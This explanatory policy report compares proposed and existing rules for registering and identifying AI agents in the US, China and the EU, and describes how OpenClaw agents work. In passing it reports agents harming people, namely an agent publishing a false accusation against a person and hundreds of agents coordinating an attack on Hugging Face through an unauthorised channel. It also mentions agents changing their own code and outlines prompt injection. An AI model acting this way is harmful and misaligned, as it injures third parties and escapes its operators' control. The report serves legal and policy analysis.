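A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, run a register for private operators of AI agents. Registration would give an agent access to the largest online platforms, and operators who did not want that access would not have to register. China's government issued a policy document in May 2026 that also covers registration and digital identities for agents, but accounts disagree on whether it is binding.

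### The platforms and agents that Warner's bill covers

The bill's full name is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. It is mainly a competition measure. Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026) presents it as a way for start-ups to compete with the biggest technology companies on equal terms. Large platforms would have to admit other companies' agents and could not favour their own. Warner (2026) released a discussion draft for comment on 29 June and introduced the bill three weeks later as S. 5051.

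Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These include social networks, shops, personal finance services and AI services. The bill would cover GitHub, where MJ Rathbun was active, only if GitHub has that many US users who count as customers or subscribers, and it would not cover a small blog host.

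The draft covers "custodial user agents", which are software agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The definition does not mention AI, so an ordinary script could qualify. Vague, open-ended instructions might exclude an agent, and MJ Rathbun may not have met the definition because its operator seems to have given it little more than a personality file and some brief messages.

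A "provider" is any entity that operates or offers such agents, and the provider registers, not the agent. The FTC's register would therefore list people and companies, and a provider would need only one registration however many copies its agent made of itself. The draft also counts users who run an agent purely on their own behalf as providers, so a hobbyist with one self-hosted agent would have to register in the same way as OpenAI before the agent could use a platform's official interface.

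It is unclear whether the introduced bill keeps this clause. The bill is 25 pages long, the same as the draft, according to the official record, the US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). This suggests that Warner made few large changes, but a three-line clause could be removed without changing the page count. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which analysed the introduced bill, writes that the bill assumes consumers will get their agents from third-party providers, and the firm does not mention people who run their own. This is only weak evidence that the clause was removed, because most of the June draft gives the same impression.

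Removing the clause might not help hobbyists, because although it burdens them, it also makes clear that they can register and use the interface. Without it, someone with a self-hosted agent might have to argue that a private individual is an "entity", or switch to a company's agent.

### Registration, evaluation and removal

A provider would have to register before any of its agents used a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register through self-attestation, in which they declare that they meet the terms. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

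The draft makes access depend on registering, not on passing the evaluation, so an agent could apparently use a platform for up to six months before anyone had looked at its provider's declaration. It also does not say what happens after a failed evaluation. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* says the register should keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful software, such as the quiz app that collected data for Cambridge Analytica. An app like that could presumably fill in a self-attestation form. However, the same document refers to certification bodies as a way to speed up "pre-vetting", so Warner may intend more checking before access than the draft requires.

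Certification would be optional. A certifier would publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and periodically assess whether providers meet them. If a certified provider came before the FTC, the agency would presume it had complied unless the evidence showed otherwise. The FTC could not recognise a certifier that a single provider or large platform owned, or that got most of its revenue from one. This would stop Meta from certifying its own agent, but several providers could still share a certifier that was lenient with all of them.

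The FTC could remove a provider from the register if the provider or one of its agents breached the duties. Platforms could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraudulent or malicious activity, or if the customer had withdrawn consent. They could also set privacy and security standards and turn away agents that fell short. A platform that did this would have to explain its reasons to the provider, send the FTC a report for publication and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal to the FTC.

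### Duties to the user

The draft gives each agent a set of duties that resemble those of a trustee or financial adviser:

- protect the privacy and security of the user's data;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing the user foreseeable harm or departing from the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- use the data only as needed for the task, and never for advertising, profiling or sale;
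- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
- pass its authority to another entity's agent only with the user's specific permission.

The provider must take reasonable measures to ensure its agents comply. Neither a contract nor the user's consent can remove these duties.

All of these duties protect the person the agent works for. An agent that published a false accusation against a stranger would not break any of them unless it also harmed its own user or went against the user's wishes. Users, large platforms and the agents themselves can use the complaints procedure, but the draft does not define "user", so a victim with no account on the platform might not be able to complain. The draft also requires an interagency working group to propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and mistakes by agents,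 but only harm to businesses and the government.

The FTC would treat a violation as a breach of its rules against unfair or deceptive practices and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 per violation. At that rate, a company whose agents wronged 10,000 users could in theory owe more than $530 million, while someone whose agent served only themselves could be fined for only one violation.

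### What a hobbyist would have to do

Suppose that Dana runs an open-source agent on a computer at home, and wants it to compare prices and place orders on a large shopping site. If the introduced bill keeps the clause on personal use, Dana would have to go through several steps:

1. Dana registers with the FTC as a provider, perhaps by filling in a self-attestation form.
2. Dana gives the agent a documented authorisation that limits what it can do, for example to orders under $200, and that Dana can revoke.
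3. The agent connects to the shop's interface and proves that it is acting for Dana and that its provider is on the register. NIST would identify protocols for this or write model standards itself.
4. Dana makes sure that the agent meets the shop's privacy and security standards. If the shop refuses it, Dana has about two weeks to fix the problem and can appeal to the FTC.
5. The agent keeps a record of everything it does, and Dana takes reasonable measures to make sure that it follows the duties.
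6. Within 180 days of the registration, the FTC or a certifier evaluates it.

The first two steps are easy, and the software could probably handle the third and fifth automatically if its developers added the right features. The fourth could be the hardest, because a shop would write its standards with companies in mind and might require security audits that no hobbyist could afford. The standards have to be reasonably necessary to address a threat, so Dana could object to an excessive one, but few people would go through a federal appeal to automate their shopping. The shop could also charge a fee if the agent made too many requests. Warner's example of excessive use is an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour, which a badly configured hobby project could easily do.

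Some of the duties make little sense for Dana, who would be both the person bound by them and the person they protect. The ban on using personal data for advertising is the oddest case. If Dana sold pottery and asked the agent to write an advert based on past orders, the agent would arguably be using a user's data for a forbidden purpose, and Dana could not consent to it. The FTC would be unlikely to pursue this, but an exemption for people who run agents only for themselves would be simple to write and would not reduce anyone else's protection.

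The FTC might also struggle with the volume of registrations. If 60,000 hobbyists registered at around the same time, the agency and its certifiers would have to evaluate about 333 registrations a day to finish within 180 days. They could do this only by checking most of them briefly, so the register would contain little more than what people had chosen to declare.

### Registration as the price of access

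The draft's duty to register applies only to providers whose agents use the platforms' interfaces. Someone whose agent sorts files, writes a blog or trades on small websites could leave it unregistered without breaking this law. Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* likewise notes that the draft is not a general law on AI systems.

This design avoids the main weakness of the Citizens Band licence because registering would bring a benefit. A registered provider would have a legal right to bring its agent onto platforms that might otherwise block it, and could appeal to a regulator.

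The right's value depends on how well platforms keep unregistered agents out. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill does not address agents that work in their users' browsers and instead has agents enter through a separate "door". Platforms could presumably keep blocking browser-based agents if they could detect them. But a hobbyist whose unregistered agent already works well in a browser would gain little from registering, and would take on duties, record-keeping and possible fees.

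The draft also does not clearly require platforms to check that an agent's provider has registered. It says they "may" refuse an agent whose provider has not, whereas Hadfield's proposal would require everyone who deals with an agent to check. Warner's own summary is stricter, stating that only registered agents will be able to access large platforms to act for a user. If the final text left the choice to platforms, one that wanted more traffic could let unregistered agents in.

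The register would be of limited use for attribution. The draft does not list what a registration must contain, so the FTC might not hold a verified name and address, and it does not say whether the public could search the register. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the bill would create a list people could use to "establish human ownership" of agents, but the draft does not go that far. It calls for standards to verify an agent's identity and registration status, but a platform would mostly learn from these which provider an agent came from. If the provider was a company with a million customers, a victim would still need the company's records to find the right customer. Someone like Dana is both the provider and the operator, so the personal-use clause would make tracing much easier in that case.

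Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face when introducing the bill, on the day OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. The bill would probably have done nothing to stop the attack, because no consumer had authorised the agents to act on a platform and they did not come in through an official interface. Davis Wright Tremaine cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it.

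### Criticisms and the bill's status

The most serious criticism of the bill is that it leaves questions of liability open. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The bill would not settle whether the agent had legally bound the user to pay, or how the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider should share the loss if the agent had exceeded its authority. Existing rules on unauthorised payments might help, but they do not fit such cases well, because the user did authorise the agent to do something.

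A related worry is prompt injection, in which somebody hides text in a web page that an agent mistakes for instructions. A dishonest seller could use it to make an agent buy something or reveal its user's personal details. The law firm also warns that making platforms open an interface to outside agents could give attackers another way in. The draft addresses these risks by letting platforms set security standards, which is reasonable, but Biometric Update points out that large companies could use security as a pretext for keeping rivals out. The requirement to publish the standards and the reasons for each refusal should make such a pretext harder to hide, though the FTC would need enough technical staff to judge whether a security worry was genuine.

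In Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, law professor Ellen Goodman argued that the draft depends on conditions that do not exist yet, including secure, privacy-protecting interactions between agents and platforms. The draft's timetable makes this worse. Platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days of enactment, but NIST would have 180 days to identify the protocols that the interfaces might use. The Act might not take effect for a year. None of this would be hard to fix in committee, but it suggests that the bill is still some way from workable.

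The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 21 July. Warner is the only sponsor on record, and there has been no sign of a vote since the referral. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to introduce it again.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act and the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

Two bills in the House of Representatives would also require some kind of identification. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026 in response to the attack on Hugging Face. It would create new security standards for companies (Sabin, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The standards would cover how to identify, monitor and shut down potentially dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks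 (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026).

In the bill, identifying an agent seems to mean finding it on an organisation's own network and knowing what it is, rather than telling outsiders who runs it. This would suit the Hugging Face case better than Warner's register would, since better tracking inside OpenAI might have shown sooner that its own agents were behind the attack. Because the bill focuses on organisations, it would probably do little about a private person running an agent at home.

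The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915), which Laurel Lee introduced in July with support from both parties, comes closer to a general duty to carry an identifier. The bill would require automated web crawlers to identify themselves accurately and disclose their purpose when they visit a website, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026). It would also ban bots that misrepresent their identity or impersonate human users in connection with generative AI services, and the FTC could seek civil penalties.

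Lee's bill is about programs that collect data from websites, so it is unclear how far it would apply to an agent that visits a shop to buy something. Operators could not avoid its requirements by giving up a benefit, as they could under Warner's bill. But the published summary does not mention a register, so an honest label would not by itself identify who runs the agent.

### China's Implementation Opinions

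The Chinese government's Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026, a policy document, cover filing for agents in sensitive sectors, digital identities for agents and a registration platform. In Chinese regulation, filing means giving the authorities information about a product or service. Filing is formally less demanding than licensing, but for public chatbots the accompanying review has been strict enough to work much like licensing.

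Accounts of the Opinions disagree on whether they are binding and, if so, from when. The type of document partly answers this. Chinese ministries normally issue binding rules under titles such as "measures" or "provisions", while "opinions" usually set out policy for other officials to carry out. China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal rules to create penalties, and the Administrative Licensing Law has a similar restriction for licences. The Opinions therefore cannot by themselves create a fine for running an unregistered agent, which would need a basis in an existing law or in a rule that the authorities issue later.

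Companies would still be unwise to ignore the Opinions. Officials can use policy documents to decide how strictly to apply existing laws, and ministries often turn them into binding rules later. Some agent services may also have to file under older rules. Since 2022, for example, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file details within ten working days of starting the service. An account that treats filing as compulsory could therefore be right about a particular company, even if the duty doesn't come from the Opinions.

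The older filing rules apply to service providers, and a person who runs an agent only for private use would not normally be one. A filing requirement limited to sensitive sectors would also probably miss most hobbyists, since companies and institutions would run most of the agents in those sectors. But if finance counted as sensitive, for example, the authorities would have to decide whether to include an individual whose agent traded shares from a home computer.

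Digital identities could reach private operators more easily, because a website might ask any agent for one. China already has a comparable system for people. An officially voluntary national service, which took effect in July 2025, lets a person obtain a code of letters and digits and use it to sign up to websites without giving them a name. The government can link this pseudonymous code to the person. A digital identity for an agent could work the same way.

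China also has less need of an agent register to identify account holders. Its cybersecurity law requires online services to verify users' real identities before letting them post, usually through a phone number registered in the user's name. If MJ Rathbun had used a Chinese code-hosting site that followed this rule, the site would already have had a record of the operator's identity, unless the operator had borrowed or bought somebody else's account. A register would mainly add information about the agent, such as which software it used and what it was supposed to do.

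### How the two approaches differ

Warner's bill uses registration to open up a market. It has the FTC check providers because platforms would otherwise have a good excuse to exclude them. Filing in China looks more like supervision, since it gives the authorities information about agents in the fields they worry about most, whether or not the operator benefits. Because of this difference, operators would stay out of the American scheme if they had no use for the large platforms or could get in through a browser, whereas they would avoid filing in China if they expected the authorities not to notice them, as with drone owners who do not register.

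The two schemes also differ in which agents they cover. The American bill bases coverage on the size of the platform, so the same agent could need registration to post on a large social network but not on a small forum. The Chinese approach is based on sensitive sectors, so coverage depends on what the agent is used for. This seems better at picking out agents that could do serious damage, since an agent that works for a small clinic can be more dangerous than one that posts holiday photos on a network with 100 million users. However, it is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, which might organise both someone's photos and their investments.

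The American bill is more specific about penalties, which include fines for each affected user and removal from the register. But Congress has not passed the bill and may never do so, and nobody has to comply with it unless it becomes law. The Chinese document is already in circulation, and officials can act on it through existing laws. Operators in China may therefore face more pressure to comply than American operators do, even though the Chinese requirement is less clear.

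The privacy risks also differ. Warner's draft mostly protects users from the companies that provide their agents. It is much less clear about the register, and does not specify how long the FTC could keep a hobbyist's details or who could see them. It requires the public reports on refused agents to leave out personal information, and could easily be extended to protect individual registrants in the same way. In China, the larger concern is the state, which could combine an agent's digital identity with the real-name records that platforms already hold. That would make it easier to trace both fraudulent agents and critics who use agents to publish.

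The two goals also conflict within the American draft, which lets users order their agents to delete records of the agents' actions. This protects someone like Dana from a permanent log of every purchase, but an operator whose agent had harmed a stranger could use the same right to erase the best evidence of the harm. Requiring agents to keep records for a limited period, perhaps 90 days, would give victims some time to act, and the records could be released to outsiders only by court order.

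## California's bot disclosure law and anonymous speech

Since July 2019, California has required bots in some commercial and electoral settings to disclose that they are bots, but their operators do not have to register or give a name. The law, SB 1001, is narrow partly because a civil liberties group warned that a broader version would expose anonymous people. US courts would probably accept a similarly limited label for AI agents, but they would be much less likely to accept a public register of people whose agents publish opinions, because the Supreme Court has protected anonymous political speech since 1960. The European Union's rules, which took effect in August 2026, go further than California's. Under official guidance, agents should disclose whom they are acting for.

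### What SB 1001 prohibits

California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The law applies to any hobbyist, company, government agency or other person who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California. An autonomous agent with its own account would normally count as a bot, but one that shares its user's account might not if the user also posts there regularly.

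A person breaks the law only if they use a bot intending to mislead someone about its artificial identity, so failing to label a bot is not enough. Their purpose must be to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

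Suppose an operator sets up an agent to sell second-hand bicycles under the name Tom and to pass as human so that buyers will believe false descriptions. The operator has probably broken the law. If the agent describes every bicycle accurately, the operator probably hasn't, even if every buyer thinks Tom is human. The operator might also escape liability if the agent posed as human without being told to, because the law depends on what the person using the bot intended.

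The law would not cover the attack on Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun was not selling anything or seeking votes, and Shambaugh already knew it was an agent.

The law's prohibition seems to cover bots on small public websites as well as large ones. Some descriptions of the law limit it to websites with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but that threshold appears in the definition of "online platform", a term the prohibition does not use.

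### Enforcement and attempts to amend the law

SB 1001 does not name an enforcer or set a penalty. It would most likely be enforced through California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. That law lets the attorney general and local prosecutors seek up to $2,500 per violation, and lets private people sue if they have lost money. It could be used against a shop's bot, but someone who runs a political bot as a hobby could argue that running it is not a business practice.

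It is unclear whether anyone has ever enforced SB 1001. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) discusses the law at length but mentions no enforcement action. A committee analysis is not a search of court records, so it may have missed a minor case or a private settlement. But the committee was considering whether to strengthen the law and would have had good reason to mention a successful prosecution.

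The bill, AB 410, would have covered any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, whatever the bot's purpose. Under the committee's version, operators would have had to make sure their bots identified themselves at first contact and answered truthfully when asked. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee stopped it from advancing in August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The 2018 wording still seems to be in force, since the 2026 version of the California Legislature's *California § 17941* (2018) lists no amendment.

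California has instead passed separate laws aimed at companies. Users harmed by violations of the state's new law on companion chatbots can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025), a note by the law firm Olshan. Another law, signed in September 2026, bans businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from passing off customer-service chatbots as human (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Both laws are clearer than SB 1001 about who can enforce them, but neither is aimed at private people who run agents.

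### How checking for bots can unmask people

The bill that became SB 1001 was originally much broader. It covered bots used for any purpose and required platforms to let users report suspected bots. After a report, a platform would have had 72 hours to decide whether to label or remove the account.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a non-profit that defends civil liberties online, opposed this version. A label does not name anyone, but a platform has to work out which accounts need one. EFF (2018) explained that platforms can guess which accounts are bots from internet addresses, mouse movements and the timing of keystrokes. These methods can misclassify people who use privacy tools such as Tor, or who dictate their posts because of a disability. They also work poorly on accounts that a person and a program run together.

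Someone wrongly labelled as a bot would want to appeal. EFF pointed out after the law passed that the platform might then demand proof of identity. An anonymous person would have to give their name or let readers think they were a machine.

Even a fairly accurate detector could put many people in this position. Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 3 percent are bots, about the share of accounts that Meta estimated were fake in late 2024. If the detector catches 95 percent of bots and wrongly flags 2 percent of humans, it will flag 28,500 bots and 19,400 humans, so about two in five flagged accounts would belong to humans.

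This has probably become a bigger problem since 2018. The Assembly committee cites a study of 1,000 people in which most could not tell human social media posts from bot posts. As behaviour becomes a less reliable sign of whether an account is human, platforms have more reason to ask for identity documents.

EFF also expected people to abuse the reporting system. In an April letter to a Senate committee, EFF (2018) cited cases of people using platforms' existing rules to silence their opponents, including Black Lives Matter activists and democracy campaigners in Vietnam. Supporters of the bill said a label was harmless compared with removal, but EFF replied that a label can be as damaging as a ban if it makes everyone ignore the person.

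EFF's other main objection was that bots often carry human speech. Artists and satirists use them, and some works depend on the audience not knowing whether a person is behind the account. In a second letter, EFF (2018) argued that concern about bots manipulating shoppers or voters could not justify making such artists disclose their methods.

The legislature removed the reporting system, limited the law to deceptive commercial and electoral uses, and changed the definition of a bot. EFF welcomed these changes. They addressed its objections fairly well, but left the law hard to violate or enforce.

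### Talley and McIntyre

*Talley v. California* (1960) concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of its writers and distributors. Manuel Talley had handed out leaflets calling for a boycott of shops that sold goods from companies that would not hire minority workers. A court fined him $10. The city defended the ordinance as a way to find people responsible for fraud, false advertising and libel, an argument close to the modern one for identifying agents' operators.

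The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down. It held that forcing people to identify themselves could deter them from peacefully discussing important matters, and noted that persecuted groups had often relied on anonymity to criticise those in power. The ordinance covered every handbill, whether or not it was fraudulent or libellous. The Court left open whether a city could pass a narrower rule aimed at fraud or libel.

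*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) concerned Margaret McIntyre, who handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because it required election leaflets to carry a name and address. The Supreme Court ruled for her, seven to two, holding that a state can restrict such political speech only with a narrowly tailored rule that serves an overriding interest. Ohio already had laws against false statements in elections, so it did not need to identify every honest leafleter as well. The majority called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought it more often helped people avoid responsibility for what they said.

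McIntyre's leaflets were anonymous, but she handed them out in person, and a school official saw her and complained. Someone whose agent publishes from a rented server can be much harder to find, so a court might give more weight to the state's interest in identification than the Supreme Court did in 1995.

### Four rules for agents

The table gives a rough forecast of how four rules would fare in a US court. The outcomes are uncertain because the cases are about people, not AI agents.

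| Rule | Publishing and political speech | Purchases and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| A label saying "AI agent" | Probably lawful for deceptive uses, doubtful for all uses | Lawful |
| A confidential register of operators | Doubtful unless narrow | Probably lawful |
| A public register of operators | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful |
| The operator's name on every message | Unlawful in most cases | Probably lawful |

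A label leaves the operator anonymous, so *Talley* and *McIntyre* do not directly rule it out. But the government would be forcing people to say something, which courts also restrict. The Assembly committee argued that a label for all humanlike bots would be constitutional because it doesn't depend on the bot's views and people have a strong interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine. EFF thinks such a broad rule would be unconstitutional, but accepts that targeted labels may be justified, for example on bots that try to sway an election.

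A confidential register would hide names from readers but not from the government. The closest precedent is probably *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Court struck down California's demand that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised confidentiality but had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 donor forms on its website. It had also rarely used the forms to investigate fraud, and could have requested a particular charity's records instead. An agent register could have the same weaknesses if it collected a million names to trace a few dozen offenders. But the case for collecting names in advance is stronger for agents, because the victim of an unidentified agent doesn't know whom to ask, as California did with charities.

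A public register would be harder to defend. In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Court struck down an Ohio village's rule that people going door to door for a cause must first register with the mayor. The village gave a free permit to anyone who filled in the form, but the Court still objected to making people inform the government before speaking to their neighbours. A confidential register could also be vulnerable to this objection if operators had to join it before their agents could publish anything.

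A rule requiring a name on every message would be essentially the same as the one Los Angeles applied to Talley. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Court also rejected a Colorado requirement that people collecting petition signatures wear name badges, partly because a badge exposed them to harassment while they were speaking. It was more comfortable with the state's separate requirement that they file a sworn statement with their name and address afterwards. The Court has, however, allowed rules that require paid election advertisers to give their names.

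Operators might get less protection when their agents write without instructions. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Barrett suggested that a machine's output may be too loosely connected to a human choice to count as that human's protected expression. The Assembly committee used this argument to defend labels. The argument is less helpful for defending registers, because a register exposes the operator even if the agent wrote the message. But an operator who blames the agent for a libellous post, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, would have trouble also claiming the post as their own anonymous speech.

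Purchases are different because the seller usually has a legitimate reason to know who will pay. In the Stratton case, the Court suggested that a rule limited to commercial activity and fundraising might have been acceptable. California already similarly requires automated phone calls to begin with a live person giving the name, address and telephone number of the business behind the call.

Payments and speech sometimes overlap. Buying a book or donating to a campaign can reveal a person's beliefs, and an agent that publishes a newsletter may also pay for web hosting. If a payment rule identified the agent's operator, the state could use the payment record to find an anonymous writer. A legislature could prevent this by allowing access to those records only in disputes over payments or under a court order.

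### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the people or companies that supply AI systems under their own name, to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Unlike SB 1001, it requires no proof of deception and is not limited to sales and elections. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated content, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add them.

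The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the first duty to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or conclude contracts. Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely. One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough.

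This is closer to a name on every message than to California's label, but its legal force is doubtful because the guidelines are not binding and Article 50 itself mentions only the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines don't specify whether the agent must give a full name. They suggest that agents could prove their identity and authority with electronic credentials, such as those in the EU's digital identity wallets, but do not require it.

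The AI Act's duties for deployers, meaning those who use a system, do not apply to people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Someone who runs an agent as a hobby therefore has no duty to label its articles, although the agent's provider still has to build in the disclosure. Article 50 applies to providers even if they release their systems as open source, but not to people who supply only components.

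Professional deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They can omit the label if a human has properly reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. According to the guidelines, readers should then be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce these duties, and anyone affected can complain. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Small companies face the lower of the two limits.

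### Dissidents and people harmed by agents

People who most need anonymity may have good reasons to use an agent. A dissident in exile, with relatives still within reach of the police at home, could run one that publishes news of arrests there. A whistleblower could have an agent rewrite a disclosure so that colleagues would not recognise the writing style. Oakland Privacy, a group that opposed AB 410, told the Assembly committee that people also use false names online to avoid being harassed or losing their jobs. One of its members had built a bot that announced when Bay Area councils were due to discuss surveillance technology. The bot did not pretend to be human, so a label would not have harmed it, but a public register could have revealed its maker's identity to anyone who disliked its posts.

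A confidential register reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Hackers could steal the names, or a later government could change who may see them. Dissidents could not undo the exposure, and the risk of it may deter them from publishing even if the names never leak.

Anonymity can also leave an injured person with nobody to sue. Targets of harassment need anonymity, but they also need a way to stop their harassers, and agents make harassment easy. In *McIntyre*, the Court pointed to Ohio's laws against false election statements as an alternative to forced identification, but such laws do little good if nobody can find the person responsible.

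US courts already have a test for when a plaintiff may learn the name of an anonymous defendant. A New Jersey court set it out in *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), and several other states have followed it in some form. The plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to anonymity. The test protects a whistleblower whose employer is angry but has no serious claim, and it still helps plaintiffs who do have one.

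The procedure fails if the website has only a throwaway email address and the internet address of a privacy service. Pseudonymous identifiers with the names held in escrow, as in the August 2026 workshop design, would fill that gap with less harm to anonymous speech than a public register. Letting websites require such identifiers themselves might be the safest course legally, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private companies. GitHub could ask operators of agents to leave a verified name with an intermediary, and a dissident who did not trust the intermediary could publish somewhere else. The operator of another agent like MJ Rathbun could also go elsewhere, but the agent would then have a harder time reaching the volunteers who work on GitHub.

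## Open-source agents run on private machines

OpenClaw, the free program behind the matplotlib incident, lets anyone run an agent on their own computer and rewrite its code. Open-source developers have good reasons to think that rules for such software would burden harmless hobbyists and miss people who intend harm. Their objection applies most strongly to duties on publishers of free code, and less to checks by the companies an agent relies on. Most private operators probably need a model hosted by a company, because the hardware to run a good one comfortably at home cost about $30,000 in May 2026.

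### How OpenClaw works

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025. Its central part is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine. The Gateway contains no AI model, so the operator chooses one and connects the Gateway to it, either with a key to an account at the company that hosts the model or by running the model on their own hardware.

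The operator then connects the accounts the agent will use. OpenClaw's *Works with everything* lists more than twenty messaging services, along with web browsing, home automation and phone calls through carriers such as Twilio. Text files hold the standing instructions. According to GoDaddy's *How does OpenClaw work*, SOUL.md sets the agent's personality and tone, and MEMORY.md stores facts and preferences.

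Suppose an operator sends the agent a Telegram message asking it to move a dentist's appointment. The Gateway adds the standing instructions and any relevant memories to the message and sends everything to the model. The model replies with an action, such as checking the calendar. The Gateway carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Turing Post describes another file, HEARTBEAT.md, that schedules turns for the agent, so it can also start work when nobody has messaged it.

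Operators can add skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that an agent can also extend itself by installing skills from a marketplace or changing its own code. An agent may therefore gain abilities that its operator never planned for.

### How many people run it

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of OpenClaw's users. The largest figure comes from the OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that now looks after the project. It announced "4.5 million new claws being born every week" without defining a claw. If each claw were a new user, OpenClaw would gain about 117 million users every six months, which is hard to believe. The figure may include test copies, reinstallations and agents started by other agents.

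The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations running in early April. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 reachable from the internet in late March. These figures contradict each other, because every reachable installation is also running. The lower figure may be an earlier count of reachable installations. Internet scans miss people who set up the software safely, and they count a person with three agents as three people.

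OpenClaw's GitHub page had more than 360,000 stars in May, but people can star a page without running the software. The number of private operators could plausibly be anywhere from around a hundred thousand to several million, so a regulator would need to conduct a survey before it could publish a compliance rate.

Public interest in OpenClaw has also cooled substantially since March, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026). *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 65,175 skills in OpenClaw's public registry in June, nearly double the number in March, but found that people were adding new ones much more slowly by May. Development picked up again over the summer. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reports that the release of 30 August contained roughly half of all the code contributions the project had ever accepted.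 Many of the release's new features, such as shared sessions and permissions for different staff, are for companies. A law written for the hobbyists of early 2026 might therefore take effect when a large share of users are employees.

### The companies an agent depends on

An agent on a private machine still deals with several outside companies, and a rule could apply to any of them or to the operator.

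| Where a rule could apply | What it can see | What it could do | What is lost if the model runs at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | The account, the payment details, the agent's instructions and the model's replies | Check customers' identities, suspend an account, answer a court order | All of this |
| Hosting company | Who pays for the machine and how much traffic it sends | Pass on warnings, switch the machine off | All of this, if the agent runs at home too |
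| Payment service | Who paid whom, and how much | Require registration, freeze an account | Nothing |
| Website or messaging service | The account, its internet address and what it posts | Ask for an identifier, block the account | Nothing |
| Operator | Potentially everything | Register, supervise the agent, pay damages | Nothing, but fewer companies can help a victim find the operator |

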